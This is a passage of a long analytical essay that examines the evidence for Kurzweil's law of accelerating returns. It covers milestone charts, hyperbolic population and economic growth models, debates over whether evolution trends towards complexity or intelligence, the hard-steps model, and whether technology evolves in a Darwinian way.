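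Lanier also points out that a pessimist could choose milestones with the opposite trend. A chart of Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars probes would show space exploration slowing to a stop.

Even if the objection is right, some of the crowding on the chart is surely real. People made much the same kind of stone hand axe for more than a million years, while no modern tool has stayed the same for even a century. But the chart would look like this with or without acceleration, so we can't use it to work out how much has occurred, or whether it began 10 billion years ago or 10,000.

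### Extending the line

Kevin Drum, a blogger who agreed with Kurzweil about thinking machines, noticed that one version of the chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. In *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly, he extended the line to the previous month. On the extended chart, inventions on the scale of agriculture or the computer should by then have been arriving about once a week.

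Kurzweil replied by email that "it is not valid to extend the line". A logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show the future, and he had used the log-log plot only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He said a forecast should use an ordinary time axis, on which exponential progress forms a straight line if the vertical scale is logarithmic.

Kurzweil is right about the axis, but his reply means that a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" can't give a date for the Singularity. Plotting the milestones on an ordinary time axis doesn't give a date either, because they don't form a straight line there. In an exponential trend, the gaps between milestones would halve at regular intervals. In Modis's data, the gap took about a billion years to fall from 1 billion years to 570 million. Between the Renaissance and the 1950s, less than five centuries apart, it fell from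 314 years to 45. The trend is much steeper than exponential, so the milestones don't support the exponential that Kurzweil wants to extend.

### Korotayev's formula and Panov's list

The best defence of the chart comes from a scholar who thinks Kurzweil misread it. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turns each gap upside down. A gap of 100 years becomes a rate of one hundredth of a milestone per year. He then looks for the curve that best fits these rates and finds a hyperbola:

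y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year and y is the number of milestones per year. The fit has an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years around the time of Christ, one per century around 1829 and an infinite rate in 2029.

Korotayev then turns to a second list, which the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled in Moscow at about the same time as Modis was working in Geneva. Neither knew of the other, and none of Panov's thirty sources, most of them Russian, appears in Modis's bibliography. Panov's list has 20 turning points, compared with 27 in Modis's, and many of the events are different. Yet the best-fitting hyperbola for Panov's list is y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, which is almost the same formula as for Modis's, and its R² is also 0.999. Korotayev has many complaints about how both men chose, described and dated their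 events, and he began to take the lists seriously only when he saw how closely the formulas agreed.

A list-maker who spaces milestones logarithmically would produce most of this striking agreement. Since the gap is 1 divided by the rate, each gap under the first formula is about 49 per cent of the time left until 2029. For an event a million years ago, it hardly matters whether we count to 2029 or to 2000. So over nearly its whole range, the formula only restates the rule that each milestone is about twice as old as the next.

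The R² is less impressive than it sounds, because the ages of the events range from 50 years to 10 billion. Across those eight powers of ten, an error of 50 per cent in one gap barely affects the fit. Events placed at random on a logarithmic timeline of this length would typically give an R² of about 0.96, and a list-maker who roughly evened out the spacing would easily reach 0.999.

The two dates, 2029 and 2027, depend almost entirely on the last few milestones, because shifting an older event by a few decades changes nothing. Modis's last gap runs from 1950 to 1995, and Panov's runs from 1950 to 1991, the year the communist bloc collapsed. Without the gap after 1950, the best date for Modis's list drops to around 2010. The two dates agree largely because both men, writing soon after 2000, chose one milestone in 1950 and another in the 1990s. Panov himself used a different method on his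 list and got a singularity date of 2004. Korotayev also warns against taking the match too seriously and attributes much of it to coincidence.

Using separate sources protects a list against copied mistakes, but not against a bias that all the sources share, such as a greater interest in recent centuries than in distant ones. Western and Russian textbooks of the late twentieth century could share this bias, despite their many differences, because they were all written from the same point in time.

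Korotayev treats the differences between the lists as proof that Modis and Panov worked independently. But the differences also raise a doubt about the law. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. If evolution had gone through a definite series of leaps, two careful observers should have picked out many of the same ones. The lists mainly share their spacing, which a list-maker controls. A defender could answer that if change did speed up, any two samples of events would show it. That is possible, but finding out whether the spacing reflects evolution or the list-makers' choices would take lists compiled in other centuries, or a definition of a milestone fixed in advance.

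Even if the hyperbola is real, it doesn't imply the future Kurzweil predicts. Korotayev sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by several orders of magnitude around 2029. He thinks the date marks a turning point, after which the pace of change will slow over the long term, and that the slowdown began some decades ago.

### Milestones that fell due

Modis has used his own data to make forecasts that we can now check. He assumes that every canonical milestone is equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. A shorter gap after a milestone therefore means that it added more complexity, so a forecast of complexity also gives the dates of future milestones. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) compares two curves he fitted to the milestones up to the 1990s.

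| Next milestones after the internet | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential here is a function of the milestone's number, not of the year. Each gap between milestones is less than half the one before, so all later milestones, however many, would have followed by about 2022. Modis associates this curve with the Singularity and prefers the logistic, in which change has already reached its fastest pace. He reported that none of the five milestones had appeared. There had been many small ones, but nothing like the internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

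In his 2025 paper, Modis counted the arrival of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. It came 28 years after the internet, while the exponential had predicted a gap of about 14 years and the logistic 38. The logistic was closer by only four years. The exponential did much worse on the total number of milestones, since it predicted five by 2021 and Modis counted one by 2023. Read literally, Korotayev's hyperbola fails in a similar way, because it puts the next four milestones after 1995 at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026.

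These results count against an ever faster series of milestones, but the test is weak. Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and he has a theory about when the next one should come. Someone else might have added the smartphone or gene editing, which would have kept the exponential trend going for a few more years. Modis's new fit puts the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. For that to be right, none of the many developments in AI before then could count as a separate milestone.

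Modis has conceded that the whole pattern may be an illusion. After someone told him that he should have included Facebook, he wrote in his 2012 chapter that people naturally remember fewer events from the more distant past, and that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

He now gives two replies. The first is that the most important events of the past 700,000 years are likely to have survived in memory. The second is that his forecasts depend mostly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything so big. The second reply addresses forgetting, but not the tendency to overrate recent events, which misleads Schmidhuber's imaginary historian over a period of only 80 years. That tendency most affects the latest milestones, the ones he says his forecasts mostly depend on.

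### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Korotayev has one more argument, which doesn't depend on anybody's choice of milestones. The same kind of formula fits the growth of the human population, and counting people is far less subjective than ranking inventions. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American scientist, published it in *Science* in 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over roughly the past two thousand years:

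population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until 13 November 2026)^0.99

They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can master its environment better and grow even faster. The formula reaches infinity on von Foerster's birthday in 2026, a Friday. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he didn't believe that the human race would become infinite. The article was partly an argument for birth control.

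The date passed three weeks ago.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | a little over 8 billion |

The formula did well for three decades. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 item from *Science* headed "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the population fell behind the formula around 1993. Korotayev finds that it had begun to leave the hyperbola in the early 1970s, because families were having fewer children, but it had been ahead of the curve and took about twenty years to drop below it. For the day before doomsday, the formula gave a population of about 60 trillion.

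Korotayev bases his expectation of a slowdown on this example. For centuries the population followed a curve that led to infinity, then left it about half a century before the date when it would have become infinite. He thinks that technology is doing the same. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that technology will slow down. Population growth slowed because people with more money, more schooling and access to contraception chose to have smaller families, and nothing equivalent makes societies choose fewer inventions as they get richer.

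The population figures also suggest that recent milestones on the chart may have become more frequent simply because there were more people to produce them. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* follows an earlier post in which the same author argued that population growth could account for the faster pace of breakthroughs over the past two thousand years, at about two per century for every billion people. Dividing Korotayev's formula by von Foerster's gives a similar figure, about one milestone per century per billion people, which stays nearly constant over the whole period. This acceleration is real, but it depends on the number of people, so it can't explain anything that happened before there were people.

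Population probably did not follow a single law even in human times. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted curves to data from 10,000 BCE (about 4.5 million people) to 2023 (8.06 billion). Until about 3000 BCE, growth was exponential and very slow, with the population roughly tripling every three thousand years. It then sped up gradually. Around 1700, the pace of growth suddenly quadrupled. A hyperbola with a singularity near our own time fits the data only from then until 2000, and Yakovenko's fit puts that singularity in 2030. The earlier data fit a curve that reaches infinity only in 3130, so someone who had extrapolated it in 1700 would have been off by more than a thousand years.

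Yakovenko attributes the break to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, and finds that the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide tracked population closely from 1700 to 2000. He forecasts that the population will peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion and then fall almost as fast as it rose. That date is probably much too early, since the United Nations expects the peak in the 2080s, at around 10 billion. Yakovenko gets 2030 by assuming that the curve is symmetrical around the date when its earlier trend would have reached infinity, but no known feature of human fertility requires that.

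### Explosive growth in the economy

World output has a history similar to that of population, and it matters more for the Singularity because machines can add to output without adding people. The economist David Roodman studied it in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, to examine the growth of human society over many millennia.

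Roodman's model is related to Sandberg's formula X′ = gX^φ, but adds random shocks at every moment. It therefore produces a range of possible futures, each with a probability, rather than a single curve like Korotayev's or von Foerster's. When Roodman fits the model to the historical estimates, growth is faster than exponential. In nearly every simulation that starts from the 2019 level, output reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. The latest version of the paper, Roodman (2026), gives the same date.

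In the abstract of *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) calls the infinity implausible. He doesn't treat it as a forecast, but he doesn't think its implausibility alone discredits the method either. When he adds natural resources to the model, the infinities disappear and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable over the long term than a century or so of steady growth in rich countries would suggest. This claim is much more modest than Kurzweil's, and it allows for disaster as well as abundance.

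The model fits the recent past poorly. It implied that the world economy would be growing by about 7 per cent a year by 2020, more than twice the usual rate. The date of the infinity also varies. Korotayev recalls that he and his colleagues once fitted a hyperbola to a different series of world output and got 2005, the same year that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had found in 1976. Nothing unusual happened to growth in 2005.

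Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, proposes an explanation that would reconcile the long acceleration with the steady growth since. For most of the past 10,000 years, economic growth increased the population, which sped up growth further, as in Kremer's model. Then richer societies began to have fewer children, which broke the loop. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, extra output could again pay for extra workers, and growth could accelerate. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year and asks whether it could happen by 2100. The argument uses history to support a mechanism, which seems better than using it to extend a curve to a date.

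Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the historical pattern itself in 2020. He objected first that the early figures are largely guesses, since nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BCE or measured its output. A curve fitted to them may therefore reflect the assumptions of the people who made them. A result in Roodman's paper gives some support to this worry, because it may mean that the historical estimates are smoother than history was. Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, but only about a fifth should fall there if the model had the size of the shocks right.

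Garfinkel also objected that a smooth hyperbola is hard to tell apart from a few separate jumps. Growth may have been slow and fairly steady for thousands of years after the spread of farming, then jumped to a new rate with the industrial revolution and stayed there. A curve drawn through both periods would bend upwards even if growth had hardly accelerated within either of them. Yakovenko's break around 1700 fits this view better than it fits a single law. But Roodman's view explains why growth should speed up at all, through the feedback between people and ideas, whereas separate jumps would each need their own explanation.

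Garfinkel has the better case on dates. If growth comes in jumps, AI could well cause the next one, and it could be at least as large as the industrial revolution. But two jumps several thousand years apart are far too few to predict when a third will come.

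## Whether biological evolution tends towards intelligence

People and their economies appear only at the very end of the period covered by Kurzweil's milestone chart. His law of accelerating returns requires that evolution was moving towards intelligence, at an increasing pace, long before anyone made a tool. Biologists mostly agree that the most complex organisms alive today are more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago. They disagree about the cause, and few of their explanations involve a drive towards intelligence.

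### Selection without a goal

In *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025), the biologist Jerry Coyne reduces natural selection to a syllogism. If organisms vary genetically, and some variants help their carriers leave more copies of their genes, then those variants will become more common. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful, and selection can't favor a variant because it will contribute to a useful brain in a million years.

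Selection can favour simplicity too. Tapeworms, Coyne's example, lost their digestive system and much of their sensory equipment after their ancestors began living inside other animals. Brains need a particularly large amount of energy. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, so selection favours a smaller brain wherever extra thinking doesn't bring in enough extra food or offspring.

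The British philosopher Mary Midgley coined the term "escalator fallacy" for the view that evolution is a steady climb, with humans near the top and something better still to come. In *Evolution as a Religion* (1985), she traced this view to Lamarck and Herbert Spencer, whereas Darwin pictured evolution as a branching tree. One of her examples was the biologist William Day, who expected humanity to give rise to a superior species called Omega man. On Darwin's tree, every living species sits at the tip of a branch, and a bacterium has as long a line of ancestors as a human. Evolution looks like a climb towards humans only when someone traces our branch and ignores the others.

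Biologists, too, have often believed that evolution tends towards greater complexity. *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* quotes the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea's remark that increasing complexity was "still the conventional wisdom" in his field. McShea suspected that this belief was partly psychological. *Complexity and technological evolution* lists some of his suggestions, including that a few spectacular cases colour our view of the whole, and that we mistake older organisms for simpler ones because they look less familiar.

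According to *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), the leading twentieth-century evolutionists George Gaylord Simpson, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Ernst Mayr thought that so few evolutionary paths lead to intelligence that it probably wouldn't appear twice in the visible universe. Another, Francisco Ayala, put the chance of an intelligent species evolving on an Earth-like planet that already has single-celled life at less than one in 10 to the power of a million. His number can't be much more than an expression of confidence, because nobody knows how many other paths would have led to some kind of intelligence. Frank Tipler, who wrote the paper, nevertheless expected life to fill the cosmos and become God.

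### Gould's wall

In *Full House* (1996), the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained how complexity could rise without any push upwards. Life began about as simple as it could be, and hardly anything simpler than a bacterium can live on its own. Gould compared this limit to the wall of a bar. A drunk who staggers at random on the pavement outside will always end up in the gutter, because the wall blocks him on the other side.

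Suppose 1,024 lineages start at level 1, the lowest possible level of complexity. In each round, half the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 1, where the other half stay where they are.

| Rounds | Lineages at level 1 | Average level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 512 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 384 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 10 | 252 | 3.1 | 11 |

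After ten rounds, average complexity has tripled, although every lineage above level 1 was as likely to lose complexity as to gain it. Level 1 is still the most crowded, with 252 lineages against 210 at each of the next two levels. Gould thought life followed the same pattern. Bacteria have always been by far the most numerous organisms, although plants outweigh them. The single lineage at level 11 moved up in all ten rounds, so a historian from that lineage who studied only her own ancestors would find ten increases in complexity and no decreases.

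This kind of rise slows down. The average goes up by 2.1 levels in the first 10 rounds, 4.6 in the first 40 and 9.6 in the first 160, because a random spread widens only with the square root of time. Kurzweil needs a rise that speeds up. He could get one by assuming that each step multiplies complexity by a fixed factor, which would make the average grow exponentially. But whether the same history slows down or speeds up would then depend on the unit of complexity, and biologists have not agreed on one.

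Gould showed that the rise in complexity doesn't require evolution to favour complex species, but evolution may have favoured them anyway. A long tail of complex species would appear in both cases, so we can't tell from the shape of the distribution which one happened.

### McShea's tests

In 1994, McShea proposed ways to distinguish passive trends from driven ones. In a passive trend, the maximum or average rises because lineages spread at random away from a lower limit. In a driven trend, change in one direction is systematically more likely across lineages.

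His first test is whether the minimum rises. In a driven trend, something pushes all lineages upwards, so the simplest ones should rise too, whereas in a passive trend they stay near the lower limit. T. Ryan Gregory's *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates this with simulations in which the average rises in both cases but the minimum rises only in the driven one.

The second test compares ancestors with their descendants. It uses only ancestors that are already some way from the wall, because, as *Evolutionary Trends* points out, the descendants of a very simple species will probably be more complex whatever the cause. If increases in complexity clearly outnumber decreases in these comparisons, the trend is driven.

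The third test, which doesn't require fossils, uses groups of related species from the complex end of the distribution, where the wall can't affect them. If the trend is passive, the species in each group should spread about evenly towards lower and higher complexity. If it is driven, each group should have its own long tail of more complex species. *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (Wang, 2001) developed this idea into a method for splitting a trend into passive and driven portions, and applied it to the size of fossil rodents and the muscles of brachiopods, a kind of shellfish.

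Researchers have since compared many traits in these or similar ways. McShea studied how much a mammal's vertebrae differ from one another. John Alroy compared the body weights of 1,534 species of North American fossil mammals. Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues measured how varied the limbs of crustaceans are, and Susanne Shultz and Robin Dunbar examined the brains of living and fossil mammals.

| Trait | Comparison | Result |
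|---|---|---|
| Complexity of life as a whole | Simplest organisms, early and now | Little change |
| Complexity of mammal backbones | Ancestors and descendants | No upward bias |
| Weight of North American mammals | Older and newer species in the same genus | Newer ones 9% heavier on average, with almost no difference among small mammals |
| Variety of crustacean limbs | Extinct and living relatives | Greater in 10 or 11 of 12 pairs |
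| Brain size relative to body size | 511 mammal species by date | Rose in some groups but not in others |

Crustaceans are the best evidence for a driven increase in complexity, since many separate lineages changed in the same direction. But having more kinds of legs doesn't necessarily make an animal more intelligent. The brain data are more relevant to Kurzweil's argument, and they don't show a general trend even among mammals. Shultz and Dunbar found that brains grew most in groups whose living members are sociable, which suggests that intelligence is an advantage only in some ways of life.

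Horses show how easily a surviving lineage can create the impression of a trend. They hardly changed in size for their first 35 million years, after which some lineages grew, some stayed the same and some shrank. Textbooks used to present this history as steady growth from dog-sized ancestors. Nobody would have described it that way if only a dwarf horse had survived.

A trend can also be passive across a large group but driven within each of its smaller branches, upward in some and downward in others, as *Evolutionary Trends* describes. Steady selection could therefore have enlarged our ancestors' brains even if life in general was under no such pressure.

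If a force had pushed primates of every level of intelligence to become more intelligent, we could reasonably expect the trend to continue. But McShea pointed out that if the trend was passive, most primate species, including the most intelligent ones, would be as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

Even where complexity rose, better performance may not be the reason. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* accepts that maximum complexity has risen, for example in the number of cell types, but describes the mechanism as an open question. One candidate is constructive neutral evolution, in which a harmless mutation makes one part of a cell depend on another. Later mutations make the dependence hard to undo, so the cell's machinery becomes more complex without working any better.

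### Convergence and clever animals

The best biological evidence on Kurzweil's side is convergence, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if we could replay the history of life, nothing like us would appear. Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist whose work on early animals Gould had praised in that book, argued in *Life's Solution* (2003), however, that only a few designs work well, so evolution produces them repeatedly. He concluded that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable on a planet like ours.

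*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reports that image-forming eyes have evolved perhaps 40 times and that intelligence is widespread among animals. Crows use tools, and wolves can follow another animal's gaze. The octopus also uses tools, although its last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny and quite unintelligent marine worm.

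Mayr accepted that eyes evolve easily, but not that humanlike intelligence does. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) reports his view that such intelligence is "utterly improbable", because an ability so useful should have evolved more than once if evolution could easily produce it. The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver has pointed to Australia, Madagascar and New Zealand as a natural experiment. They were cut off from other land for tens of millions of years, and none of them produced its own technological species. He has also compared seeing a trend towards intelligence to an elephant plotting nose length through time and finding a trend towards the trunk.

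Convergent evolution suggests that fairly clever animals are likely to evolve, at least once there are animals with nervous systems. It is much weaker evidence that species able to build technology are likely, and it doesn't support the claim that evolution accelerates. Dolphins' ancestors had large brains about 15 million years ago, but no runaway increase in intelligence followed. If Conway Morris is right that only a few designs work, evolution should find fewer and fewer new ones over time.

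### Chaisson's energy measure

Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration but sees no coming break in history. He measures a system's complexity by dividing the power flowing through it by its mass. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson, 2014) gives values of 0.01 to 100 ergs per second per gram for stars and galaxies, and 1,000 to 100,000 for plants and animals.

For human societies he counts all the energy people use, including fuel. He gives about 20,000 for australopithecines three million years ago, 40,000 for hunter-gatherers, 100,000 for early farmers, 300,000 for industrial societies 200 years ago and 500,000 for the average person today. The first doubling took 2.7 million years, while at the pace of the past two centuries a doubling takes about 270 years. If the estimates are roughly right, growth has accelerated, and unlike the milestone chart, this evidence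 rests on a quantity that other people can measure. But nearly all of the acceleration comes from human culture, so it can't show that biological evolution was accelerating before humans.

Chaisson's quantity, the energy a system uses per second per gram, is a doubtful measure of complexity. Gram for gram, a resting mouse uses several times as much energy as a resting person. A three-kilowatt kettle that weighs 2.5 kilograms when full scores 12 million ergs per second per gram, about six times Chaisson's figure for people in rich countries. A computer that did the same calculations with half the electricity would score lower, even though engineers would consider it an improvement.

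Chaisson thinks new forms of complexity are "destined to emerge" and may eventually replace humanity, but he also calls evolution unpredictable. His measure of complexity is the power a system uses per unit of mass, so it could at most support a forecast that future systems will use more power for their mass.

Lineweaver (2025), in *Beyond the Second Law*, proposes a related alternative to Gould's wall. He argues that Darwinian evolution tends to increase entropy production, roughly the rate at which organisms use up concentrated energy, and that complexity rises because organisms evolve more ways to use it up. This would drive evolution towards complexity, but not specifically towards intelligence, since a bacterium that evolved to live on a new chemical would fit the trend as well as a bigger brain would.

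### The law of increasing functional information

The most ambitious recent proposal comes from a team that includes the astrobiologist Michael Wong and the mineralogist Robert Hazen. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, suggest that physics lacks a law about growing complexity, and they base one on functional information:

I = −log₂ F

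Here F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform some function at least as well as a given one. A strand of RNA ten letters long has 4^10 (about a million) possible forms. If 1,024 of these bind to a target molecule well enough, F is 1 in 1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. If only one does, the functional information is 20 bits, the maximum for a strand of that length.

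According to the proposed law, functional information increases when many different arrangements undergo selection for a function. Wong and colleagues apply this to lifeless things too, because stable arrangements outlast unstable ones. About 20 minerals formed around ancient stars, and the Earth now has more than 5,900. The best experimental support comes from the biologist Jack Szostak, who repeatedly selected and mutated RNA strands that bound to a target. The functional information of the surviving strands approached the theoretical maximum, according to Quanta Magazine.

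Hardly anyone can calculate the number outside such simple cases, as Wong and colleagues admit. Hazen told Quanta Magazine that calculating it is impossible even for one living cell. He compared the problem to the asteroid belt, where we can't calculate the motions exactly but know them well enough to steer spacecraft through. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because astronomers can measure an asteroid's position. The physicist Sara Walker, who works on a rival theory of complexity, told the magazine that she saw no objective way to test the law.

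The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch was much harsher. In extracts on Why Evolution Is True, he objects that there is no evidence that natural selection pushes towards complexity and plenty of evidence against it. He attributes complex genomes to weak selection. In a small population, chance can easily outweigh a slight disadvantage, so the population accumulates surplus genes and parts that selection would have removed from a large one. He notes that complex cells don't make proteins faster or more accurately than bacteria do. Coyne agrees with nearly all of this but disputes Lynch's claim that only a few lineages have become more complex, because he thinks most multicellular organisms have done so.

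The biologist Meredith Root-Bernstein objected to the law by pointing to the success of bacteria. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, answered that the law allows simple things to persist, and that bacteria mostly live in communities that are complex as a whole. They also wrote that the functional information of the biosphere has "clearly increased". This may well be true in some sense, but it is a strong claim, since nobody can calculate functional information even for a single cell.

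Even if the law holds, it doesn't favour intelligence, because the function can be anything that selection rewards. Wong illustrated the law for Carnegie Science with cocktail recipes, which improve because drinkers keep the ones that taste good. A tapeworm could gain functional information for life in a gut while losing its own gut and senses.

The law doesn't specify a rate of increase either. For a fixed function and a fixed set of possibilities, functional information must level off at a maximum, as it did in Szostak's experiment. It can keep rising only if new possibilities or demands appear, and Wong and colleagues expect evolution to slow without them. In *This New Theory Upends 150 Years of Established Science*, Wong and Hazen include technology among the systems that obey the law. If so, machines should get better at whatever people select them for, which need not be general intelligence.

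### Hard steps and lucky planets

All these arguments start from the history of one planet, and we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. This bias is called an observation selection effect. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) notes that anyone who studies the fossil record will find that evolution in her own past was strong enough to produce her. Our existence proves that matter can form an intelligent brain, which bears on whether engineers could build one, but we can't infer from it how often evolution produces one.

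In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the timing of our appearance suggests intelligence rarely evolves. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years, and we appeared roughly halfway through. If evolution typically produced intelligence much faster than that, we should have appeared much earlier. If it typically took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a strange coincidence, since biology and nuclear fusion are unrelated. Carter preferred a third possibility, that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than any star lasts. Nearly all planets would then run out of time, and observers would exist only on the few where intelligence happened to evolve unusually fast.

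He attributed the delay to a small number of hard steps. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), calls a step hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time". According to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), his original candidates were the genetic code and the last great advance of the brain.

The chance that a hard step happens by time t is roughly proportional to t, so the chance of completing n of them in sequence is proportional to t^n. On planets where all n steps happen, they tend to be evenly spaced, and the last one comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. Dividing the planet's age when observers appear by the habitable time it has left therefore gives a rough estimate of the number of steps. Carter assumed that the Earth had about 5 billion years left, which suggests one step. Newer estimates of 1 to 1.9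 billion years suggest between two and five. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) favours a long future and so fewer steps, but points out that even one hard step could make intelligence extremely rare.

The same reasoning weakens a popular argument that life must start easily because it appeared so early on Earth. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) argues that if evolution needs 3.5 billion years to get from the first cells to people, then people could only find themselves on a planet where life began early, even if life hardly ever begins at all. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) calls such timing "a selection effect, not a rate measurement".

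Hard steps would also count against the law of accelerating returns, because they should come at even intervals. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Mills and colleagues calculate that they are 0.84 billion years apart on average, and that the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. On Kurzweil's chart, the gaps shrink from billions of years to thousands. But people chose the events on both lists, and some supporters of hard steps had made even spacing one of the criteria.

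Mills and colleagues, writing in *Science Advances* in 2025, doubt that there were any hard steps. They argue that a step can look unique for reasons other than difficulty, such as the loss of evidence of other attempts. Plants and most algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same thing only about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, and if they had died out in the distant past, nobody would know about them.

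The first lineage to succeed with a trait can also prevent a second from doing so. Early oxygen-producing microbes may have crowded out potential rivals, and humans may have done the same to Neanderthals and other relatives.

Mills and colleagues think humans evolved so late because the Earth could not support them earlier. The air contained almost no oxygen for the first half of the Earth's history, and levels became reliably high enough for people only about 400 million years ago. Carter had assumed that the Earth was suitable from the start, but on these figures it has been suitable for humans for only the last 9 per cent of its existence. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted Carter.

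This account is the closest in the debate to Kurzweil's mechanism. Microbes released the oxygen that later allowed animals to evolve, so one stage of life made the next possible. But the pace depended on slow changes in the Earth's chemistry and perhaps in volcanic activity, and there is no reason to expect such changes to keep speeding up. Oxygen has also stayed near its present level for 400 million years, so it can't explain why intelligence evolved at the end of that period rather than near the beginning.

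The economist Robin Hanson, a leading supporter of hard steps, replied in Overcoming Bias' *Life Without Hard Steps?* He grants that any one step might have waited for oxygen or something similar. But he thinks Mills and colleagues still have to explain why the steps are evenly spaced, why the typical gap is about as long as the time the Earth has left, and why we see no sign of other civilisations. Hanson estimates that civilisations visible from far away arise about once per million galaxies, which would be surprising if every step up to our own were easy. The lack of visible civilisations is a better argument than the spacing, which is weak evidence given how people chose the steps. But it could also mean that civilisations like ours are common and seldom spread, or don't last.

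Telescopes may eventually help decide between these views. If Mills and colleagues are right, many old Earth-like planets should have oxygen-rich air, and signs of technology should be common among them.

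## Whether technology is the next stage of evolution

Even if life was never heading towards intelligence, technology might have taken over from biology and now be evolving faster. The idea is almost as old as Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). In 1863, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), people reject advanced machinery because it might come to outthink them (Stephens, *The Technological Singularity*, 2015).

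### Do machines meet the conditions?

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must vary, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. The conditions don't require genes, or even living things, so machines could meet them literally. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies a loose version of the second condition, in which each new version only has to resemble earlier ones, whether through copying, redesign or imitation.

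| | Variation | Inheritance | Unequal reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rival designs and manufacturing methods | Engineers reuse old circuits and design tools | Factories make more of the designs that sell |
| Software | Different programs and versions | Programmers copy and edit existing code | Users install some programs and abandon others |
| Trained AI models | Different data and training methods | Developers copy a model, retrain it or use its output to teach another | Companies build on some models and retire others |

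All three meet the conditions, so saying that they evolve is more than a metaphor. But the conditions are easy to meet. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, such as animals, most changes are small, traits pass from parents to offspring, and nobody chooses the winners. But engineers make large changes on purpose, because they can predict some of the effects. Companies also borrow freely from their competitors, while an animal species can't adopt a competitor's body. In 2020, for example, Microsoft rebuilt its browser, Edge, on the technology behind Google's rival Chrome.

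Microchips also aren't descended from genes. People make chips, much as beavers make dams, and a chip inherits nothing from its makers' DNA. So even if biological evolution had been accelerating, we couldn't infer from that how fast chips should improve.

Language models come closer to descending from us. *Instrumental succession* compares their initial training, on huge amounts of human writing, to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. A model starts out with habits of speech that people picked up from one another, so it inherits part of our culture, though none of our biology.

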